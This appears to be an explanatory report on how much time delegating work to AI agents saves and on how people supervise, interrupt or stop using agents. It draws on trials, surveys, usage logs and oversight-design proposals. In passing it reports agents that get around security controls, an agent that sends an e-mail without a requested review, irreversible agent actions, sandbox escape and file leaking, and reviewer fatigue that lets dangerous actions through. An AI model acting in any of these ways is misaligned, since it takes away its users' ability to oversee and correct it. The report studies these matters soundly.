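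Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

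Sixteen people is a small sample, and the data are compatible with a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. Lack of practice might also have contributed to the slowdown, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but the others showed a similar slowdown.

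It is harder to rule out that the developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work. If the extra lines were useful tests, some of the additional time was productive, but they may also have been padding.

The result may not apply to beginners or to small new projects. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which productivity rose by an average of 26%. Most of the gain was among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. However, field experiments often measure productivity by counting lines of code or finished changes. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise these counts without getting more done, for example by writing wordier code.

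### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

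METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

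Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 9.5 hours each and three take 2 hours each, so AI reduces the total time by 27.5%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 5%.

Unfinished tasks may push the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If they gave up on the longest ones, the measured average time without AI is too short. Other developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken.

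METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimate. That seems right, but it's hard to know how much larger. The developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. They may have been more accurate this time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. Including the withheld tasks would probably have raised the average speedup, though not by as much as the developers expected.

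### Newer models against older ones

One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of this design. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

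This is good evidence that a better model can save its user time, even counting the time she spends briefing it and checking its work. It doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand. Checking was also probably easier than in most jobs, because running time is a single number that anyone can measure.

METR also studied a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the pace could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company can also speed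 up by running many more agents, even if no employee spends less time working.

### What review leaves of a model's speed

For work outside software, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark provides a calculation across 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues compared the cost of an expert doing a task alone with the cost of the expert reviewing a model's output and redoing the task if the output wasn't good enough. At median wages, doing a task cost $361 on average and reviewing the output cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar to run and won 39% of its comparisons with experts, so the expected cost of trying the model first was about 1 + 86 + (0.61 × 361), or $307, a saving of $54 per task. The expected time fell by 44 minutes, from 404 to 360.

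| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone, compared with an expert | Speed with review and redoing | Cost advantage with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest model in the table and the only one that would have slowed the expert down.

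These figures are calculated, and nobody timed experts working this way. Patwardhan and colleagues took the review times from graders who were comparing pieces of work, and the working times from experts' own reports. The formula also overstates the time lost to failures. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost the comparison, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and an expert would be unlikely to redo one of those from scratch.

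The experts rated about 3% of the losing outputs as catastrophic, which is at most 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. If the reviewer missed all of them, saving 44 minutes per task would be worthwhile only if each such mistake did less harm, on average, than losing about 40 hours of work. A wrong diagnosis, one of the examples the experts were given, could easily do more harm than that.

The published time and cost analysis stops at GPT-5, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, has run GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks. Astra needed 24 turns per task, Sol 45 and each Claude model 60, but fewer turns don't necessarily save the expert time. If the review still took 109 minutes and the model took as long as GPT-5, a 70% success rate would make the expert about 1.7 times as fast as working alone. With a model that never failed, she would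 be about 3.6 times as fast.

Even the newest models fall short on ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What office workers report

Office workers report much larger time savings than the GDPval calculation gives for GPT-5. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey, taken around the turn of the year, of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting". According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, this includes 2.3 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging its mistakes.

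It is unclear whether the 11 hours saved already exclude the 6.4 hours spent botsitting. Glean writes that more than half of the time saved "comes back in another form", which suggests that workers gain only 4.6 hours a week. But they may have already subtracted the botsitting when they answered, in which case they gain all 11. It is also possible that they lose time. The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time they spend with AI, so they use it for about 17 hours a week. If the 11 hours are the manual work that AI replaced, they lose about 6 hours a week by using it. That is hard to reconcile with the 75% who said that AI makes them more productive, although METR's developers also believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

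All these figures are self-reported, and Glean sells workplace AI that draws on a company's own information. Its main conclusion, that AI wastes people's time when it lacks that information, helps Glean sell its product, though it may still be true.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) used a more representative sample. In July, 1,106 employed US adults answered questions about ten kinds of work, such as analysing data and maintaining records. They reported saving time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those in which it did most or all of it. Roughly one in six tasks took longer than before, regardless of how much of the work AI did. People probably hand over whole tasks where AI already works well, so these results don't prove that they should hand over whole tasks in general.

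Glean reports that 36% of AI sessions need substantial rework or a fresh start, while Epoch AI's respondents mostly redid or heavily reworked only 5% of outputs. The figures may differ because Glean counts sessions and Epoch AI counts outputs, and someone can restart a session three times before getting an output worth keeping. People may also make few edits because they don't check the work closely. In Glean's survey, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain.

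### Faster at which tasks

When delegating takes little time, people start doing tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) uses an example to show why this makes savings look larger than they are. Before AI, an engineer needs 1 hour to write a document and 5 hours to write a code change. She spends half of an eight-hour day on each, so she finishes four documents and 0.8 of a change. With AI, a change takes 1 hour, so she finishes four of each. METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes.

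| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 times as fast |
| The value of her day, with and without AI | 4 / 1.79 | 2.2 times as valuable |
| Her new day's work, without and with AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times as fast |

If someone is asked how much faster AI makes her, she will probably think of the eight hours of work she did today and answer "three times", although she would never have spent 24 hours doing that work by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

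When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work was ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even these lower estimates may be too high. METR was able to check public work by two of the people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and it is confident that both overstated it. Only about 2% of the people it e-mailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

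Using logs avoids relying on memory, but it still requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) had a language model estimate this from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January. By this measure, they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two agents at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5 agents.

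METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound. In a sample of eight code changes from one employee, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. The method also counts a user as working only in ten-minute periods in which they typed a message, so most of a half hour spent reading the agent's code may not count.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the working days of Codex's core contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, compared with 2% a year earlier. The contributors might not have chosen to do all of that work by hand, so those hours don't necessarily represent time saved.

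A trial that fixes the tasks in advance can show whether AI saves time on them, but it misses the benefit of taking on new ones. Estimates based on logs include the new tasks but tend to overstate their value. Researchers can ask about value directly in surveys, but the answers are reliable only if people can judge it. Two methods can also appear to agree while measuring different things. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI had made them more productive, and logs showed that AI users' typing increased more than other developers' did. But developers who type more may be getting more done or writing longer prompts.

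### Savings that disappear before the release

Delegation can save a user time while creating work for her colleagues. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the popular app stores, without a corresponding increase in downloads or reviews. The researchers attributed the difference to the human work that follows coding.

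*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A developer may truthfully report that delegating a change saved her an hour, even if a colleague spent an hour reviewing it.

### Why people misjudge the saving

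METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that measured in the same group both the time saved and how much time people believed they saved. The 39-percentage-point gap between the two therefore comes from 16 developers. New tasks can't explain the gap, because the developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Work passed on to colleagues can't explain it either, because the developers were estimating their own time.

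The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they couldn't tell how AI changed the time a task took.

The developers may have confused effort with time. Some said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. An hour that includes twenty minutes of watching an agent may feel shorter than an hour of typing. If so, AI made their work easier but didn't save them time. They may also have forgotten some of the small repairs, as the users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues tended to do.

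People's estimates of their own time savings are sometimes lower than other measures. In METR's study of transcripts, several staff members estimated their own savings, and every estimate was lower than the language model's. The staff may have been cautious because they knew about the 2025 result, or the model's estimates may have been too high.

### What still holds for newer models

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that few developers would choose today, so quoting it as a fact about current agents would be a mistake. The second trial suggests a saving, even though it probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the pilot with Fable 5 suggests that the saving has grown considerably since then.

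Review still limits how much time delegation saves, because a faster model doesn't make its user read faster. Self-reports are still a poor measure of the time saved, and better models might make them less accurate by making it easier to do large tasks that aren't worth much.

It is less clear whether people who know their work best still gain the least. They have less time to save because they already work quickly by hand. But the ten returning developers in METR's second trial saved an estimated 18%, compared with 4% for the new recruits, many of whom worked on smaller and less mature projects. If familiarity with a large project were still the main obstacle, the new recruits should have saved more. The margins of error are wide, though, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

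## When users interrupt, take over or stop delegating

Even if delegation saves time on average, it wastes time on some tasks, and a user may find out which ones only after the agent has started. She can then take back control by redirecting the agent, finishing the task herself, or no longer delegating that kind of task. Or she can keep delegating but stop watching or checking the work.

The developer in the date example redirected the agent when she told it about the invoices. If she had started approving its commands without reading them, she would have stopped supervising it. Either can be a reaction to spending too much time overseeing the agent.

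### How Claude Code users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code to study how people's supervision changes as they get used to the agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

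People approve more and interrupt more at the same time, likely because users who let the agent run can't refuse a bad action in advance and have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. They may also be better at noticing problems, or be giving Claude harder tasks that need more correction.

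Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. So in about one interruption in seven, the user took over for reasons that had little to do with the agent failing.

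Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for approval (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show that Claude asked at the right moments.

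Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent may therefore need fewer interventions, even if people intervene more readily as they gain experience.

### What the logs cannot show

The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to start about five a day, so the most experienced group excludes anyone who gave up on the agent early. If people who like automatic approval are also more likely to keep using Claude Code, average use of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

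Anthropic reports the approval and interruption trends separately, so the users who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. Logs also don't show whether a user who doesn't interrupt is watching closely and sees no reason to, or is away. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt.

After an interruption, the user may finish the task by hand or drop it, and neither would appear in the log. Tasks she never delegated would also be missing. Anthropic also warns that the results may not apply to other fields, because software is unusually easy to test. People may be slower to let an agent run where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it.

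### When to take over

When an attempt fails, the user has to compare another attempt with finishing the task by hand. The time she has already spent is gone either way. Suppose that another attempt would cost her *r* minutes and has a chance *v* of working, and that she would need *T* minutes to finish by hand from the current state. Ignoring unnoticed errors, another attempt is worthwhile if

$$r + (1-v)T < T, \quad \text{or} \quad r < vT$$

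In the 60-minute example, she might spend 2 minutes on new instructions, 2 on supervision and 12 on checking, so *r* is 16. If the agent has left nothing useful behind, *T* is 60, and she should redirect the agent if its chance of success is above 27%. If its partial work would save her 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 36%.

Taking over creates extra work. If she needs 10 minutes to work out what the agent has done and 5 to undo it, *T* is 75 and the threshold falls to 21%. It may therefore be sensible for a user to keep giving a failing agent another chance. But each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail, so at some point she should stop.

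Taking over doesn't help if the damage is already permanent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But an agent may take 100 actions in one task, and if irreversible actions were spread at random, 55% of such tasks would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending e-mail, so the true share of tasks should be lower.

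Users who lose skill at a task will take longer to do it when they have to take over, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. With the earlier figures, the developer should delegate the 60-minute task as long as the agent succeeds at least 47% of the time. Suppose that after a year without practice she would need 80 minutes to do it by hand. The threshold would then fall to 35%, so it would make sense for her to use an agent she would once have rejected as too unreliable. But each time the agent failed, she would spend 20 minutes more doing the task herself than she would have a year earlier.

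### Ceasing to supervise

If oversight (supervision and checking together) takes too much time, a user may withdraw the task or stop supervising it. The table compares the expected time for each of her options on the 60-minute task, with the same 6 minutes of briefing and 70% success rate. It assumes that, without oversight, the 30% of results that are unusable slip through, in addition to the 2% she would have missed anyway.

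| Loss from a bad result she misses | Oversight | Delegating with oversight | Delegating without oversight | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 minutes | 16 minutes | **43** | 54 | 60 |
| 150 minutes | 40 minutes | 67 | **54** | 60 |
| 300 minutes | 16 minutes | **46** | 102 | 60 |
| 300 minutes | 40 minutes | 70 | 102 | **60** |

If oversight takes 16 minutes, she should supervise whether a missed error would lose her 150 minutes or 300. If it takes 40 minutes, she should delegate without oversight when the loss would be 150 minutes and do the task by hand when it would be 300. Making oversight take longer can therefore lead users to do less of it.

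Anthropic's data on agents that other companies built with its models fit this pattern. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, so overseeing them takes more work, though these tasks may also come from experienced users who trust the agent more.

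Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the calculation above gives some independent reason to believe it.

### Which tasks people keep

Logs leave out the tasks people never delegate, so researchers have to ask about them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

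Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or their profession. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected it to save them money, and less if they worried that their life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

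People were told to imagine a system that could do the whole task, so doubts about its ability should have mattered less than usual. But they may choose differently when they are busy and a real agent is available.

People who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described how it should work. In about 66% of these answers, they asked it to help or work alongside them, and in 48% they asked it to carry out the task or produce the result. Some asked for both. Explicit requests to review, approve or override what the AI did appeared in only 9%. Perhaps people take the right to overrule an agent for granted, or don't think about it until something goes wrong.

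For paid work, Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. A person can have good reason to keep a task that could technically be automated. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research on clinicians who adopted some parts of an AI's treatment recommendations and rejected or deferred others, so a professional may take back only part of a task.

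People can also keep delegating but change the terms. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. The posts fell into six groups according to the values users expressed. In four of them, users wrote mainly about what they could configure before a run, and less about what the agent did on its own. For example, a user unhappy with how an agent handles e-mail might let it keep writing drafts but stop it from sending them.

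The kind of failure affects whether people delegate again. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, an agent getting around a security control put people off most. Willingness to delegate again averaged 2.1 out of 5 for this failure, about 0.9 points lower than for other failures. People who had experienced a given failure were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again than people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned that they could cope with it, or the people who were put off may have stopped using agents and so not taken part in the survey.

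### Regretting a task that went well

Some people feel that an agent should not have acted without explicit permission, even when the result was good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw. One task was to have it write and send an e-mail to a professor, which it did without showing them the e-mail first. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

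| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending the e-mail | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the lack of a confirmation step. One wrote that OpenClaw "did a good job" with the e-mail but that sending it unchecked was risky. Another had told it to send the e-mail but still thought it should have waited for a review.

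The file task also had high stakes, because a student could have lost marks by submitting the wrong file, but it didn't provoke the same reaction. OpenClaw only identified the file and left the student to submit it, whereas the e-mail went to another person and couldn't be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that this combination explains the different reactions, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

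The agent may not have exceeded its authority, since sending the e-mail was part of the task. The students seem to have wanted the agent to write the e-mail but let them decide whether to send it, and they may have realised this only after it was sent. The e-mail also had the lowest success rating, so some of them may just have disliked the text. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their reactions, and they might have reacted differently to an agent that showed a preview.

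Regretting a successful delegation can be rational. A student whose e-mail turned out well has still learned that the agent sends e-mails without review, and one of the next fifty may be embarrassing. None of the students ruled out using OpenClaw again, but nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

### Algorithm aversion

People also become reluctant to use an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect, even if it outperforms their own judgement or another alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Most participants chose a statistical model's forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the model do better.

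"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they had some control over its forecasts. In one study, 288 people predicted how 20 students had ranked in a maths test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use a model but were told that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. The groups with some control also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

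The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. That share rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, also found that people delegated significantly more when they could override the algorithm. Participants in their pricing experiment delegated between 45% and 86% of the time.

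These results may not carry over fully to AI agents. A forecasting model takes no extra time to use, because it needs no briefing or supervision. Being able to correct an agent helps little unless the user watches its work, which takes time. Users also rarely have a reliable error rate for an agent, like the 17.5 percentiles, so they have to estimate its reliability from the failures they see.

Stopping after a few failures can therefore be reasonable. In the 60-minute example, delegation stops being worthwhile when the success rate falls below 47%. Suppose the developer estimates her success rate from her own record. If 7 of her first 10 delegated tasks succeeded, she needs six failures in a row to fall below the threshold. If she has delegated only three tasks and two succeeded, two failures are enough. A beginner who gives up quickly may therefore look averse to algorithms when she is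 drawing a reasonable conclusion from little evidence.

### Paying to decide for oneself

People may want to make a decision themselves even when they trust the agent. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value deciding for themselves, apart from any better result it brings, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

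Each participant could make a decision about a risky project or leave it to a partner. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The participant stated the minimum effort her partner would have to put in for her to give up the decision. At that level, she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating.

In a later task, she put a price on two lotteries. Without her knowing it, one had the same chances and payoffs as deciding herself, and the other the same as delegating at her minimum. If she cared only about the outcomes, she should have given both lotteries the same price. Any difference is the extra payment she required before giving up the decision:

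$$\text{value of deciding} = \text{price of delegation lottery} - \text{price of control lottery}$$

If a participant valued the delegation lottery at 160 points and the control lottery at 140, deciding for herself was worth 20 points to her. Bartling and colleagues found that this value averaged 27 points in Switzerland.

Ferreira and colleagues added a version in which the partner was a simple computer program. Deciding was worth 36.5 points to participants in France and 40.9 in Japan, or about €0.90 and 120 yen. Participants could not gain power over another person or avoid being subject to one, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute this value to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. But the program's effort was random, so the experiment can't show what people would pay to avoid delegating to a competent AI agent.

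In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), the same participants could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests that people held back more because they wanted to decide for themselves than because they distrusted AI in particular.

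### How to tell the explanations apart

A refusal to delegate looks the same whatever the reason for it, but the reasons predict different reactions when something changes.

| Reason for not delegating | Change that should increase delegation |
|---|---|
| It takes too much time | Quicker checking |
| The user has seen the agent fail | The same known success rate, without having watched a failure |
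| The user wants to decide | A small say in the result, even if it improves nothing |
| The agent acts without asking | A preview before it does anything irreversible |

Giving people a small say in a decision may make them more willing to delegate it to an AI, either because they value control or because they hope to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the AI with a person who has the same record. People who are averse to algorithms in particular should delegate more to the person, while people who want to decide for themselves should be about as reluctant as before.

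Researchers would also have to measure how long delegation takes and ask users how long they think it takes. Suppose delegating a task would save a user 14 minutes, but she won't do it unless someone also pays her the equivalent of 10 minutes of her time. She may value doing the task herself at 24 minutes of her time, or she may wrongly believe that delegating would take longer than doing it herself. The second explanation is plausible because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected their own working time.

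An unjustified decision to stop delegating a task can also last a long time. A user who delegates too much will probably notice some of the errors and adjust, but one who has stopped delegating sees no new results. If she stopped delegating database work in 2025 because the agent kept breaking things, she may still be doing it by hand, without knowing whether a newer agent could do it well. She could find out by delegating one such task every few months on a copy of the database, though this would occasionally waste half an hour.

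## Ways to make oversight cheaper, and what they give up

Users may skip oversight or stop delegating if oversight takes too much time, so shortening it can keep some of them supervising. Most methods save time by having people check less of the work, so people miss some errors they would have caught by reading all of it carefully. Few users read everything carefully, though, so it is fairer to compare each method with what they do now.

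### Approving plans and checking at intervals

Approving a plan once and letting the agent carry it out reduces the work of supervision, because the user answers one request instead of dozens. Users also seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts, although planning first didn't save time overall in the spreadsheet experiment. This approach adds the risk that the agent departs from the plan after the user has stopped watching.

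She can catch this sooner by checking at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically read through the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

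Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

The more often an agent makes mistakes, the more checks are worthwhile. Suppose it works in three ten-minute stages, has a 20% chance of a mistake in each, and must redo everything from the first mistake onwards. With one check at the end, it spends an expected 10.5 minutes redoing work. With a check after each stage, it spends 6, so two extra checks of a minute each are worthwhile. If the chance of a mistake is only 5%, the extra checks still take 2 minutes but save only 1.4. Zhou and colleagues argued for more frequent checks partly because models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often succeeded on only 30% to 60%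 of long tasks. That reason is weaker for agents that fail less often on the same tasks.

### Matching oversight to the task

Tomašev and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that the amount of oversight should depend on the task, including its stakes, its verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome) and its reversibility (how far its effects can be undone).

If software can check the result, as with code that has good tests, the user can mostly rely on that check. For open-ended research, she needs either an agent she has good reason to trust or a lot of time to check the work herself. When a result is too subjective or too much work to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting the task until each part has its own check. A sales report might become a table that a program compares with the accounts and a page of recommendations that a manager reads. But splitting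 a task takes time, and parts that pass their own checks, as the developer's web page would have, can still fail together.

One proposal is to give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The interface would also require more of the user when uncertainty is high, such as a justification for her decision. At other times it would not interrupt her, to avoid approval fatigue.

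Tasks below the "complexity floor" are exempt from all this overhead, but only if they are low-stakes as well as short. Deleting a customer database takes a second, but the stakes are too high for it to qualify. For financial transactions and health data, Tomašev and colleagues want "safety floors", verification steps that nobody may skip for efficiency. They argue that without these floors, agents that compete on speed and price have a reason to leave out expensive checks. These design principles are sensible, but somebody would still have to measure how much attention they save.

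### Asking about fewer actions

Under risk-based approval, the agent asks only before irreversible or high-stakes actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this on the grounds that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It would also relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

Users could spend much less time supervising agents if they approved only irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of agents appeared irreversible, so users would see fewer than one prompt per 100 actions. Many people already work roughly this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched agents more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. About a quarter of those surveyed said their attention was limited or had declined.

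Asking the reviewer about fewer actions might even be safer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first. After a certain number of prompts, each additional prompt lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends the riskiest to the reviewer.

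| Prompts before attention declines | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. The assumption is also generous, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. 64% is still a lot of prompts, but the best share for ordinary work is probably much lower, because Turan chose many of the actions for being hard to judge.

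The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. A risky action labeled safe gets no human attention. For example, editing a function that formats dates looks reversible, but if the edit introduces an error, the company can't take back invoices it has already sent with the wrong date.

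### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the user chooses which folders and network addresses the agent may use, and commands within those limits run without prompts. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with free network access could leak files, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox.

Sandboxing reduces the supervision an agent needs and some of the residual loss, but it takes time to set up. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to the project can still damage the code.

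Undo makes an agent's mistakes easier to repair. If the developer can restore yesterday's version in a few seconds, she can let the agent try things she would otherwise have to approve. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback may be impossible when an agent's actions are irreversible, and those are the actions she would most want to undo. For some of them, she can have the agent work on a copy first, such as a copy of the database.

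Neither method helps her find out whether the work is right. The invoice change would have run in a sandbox without any problem, and she could have undone it easily if she had known about it.

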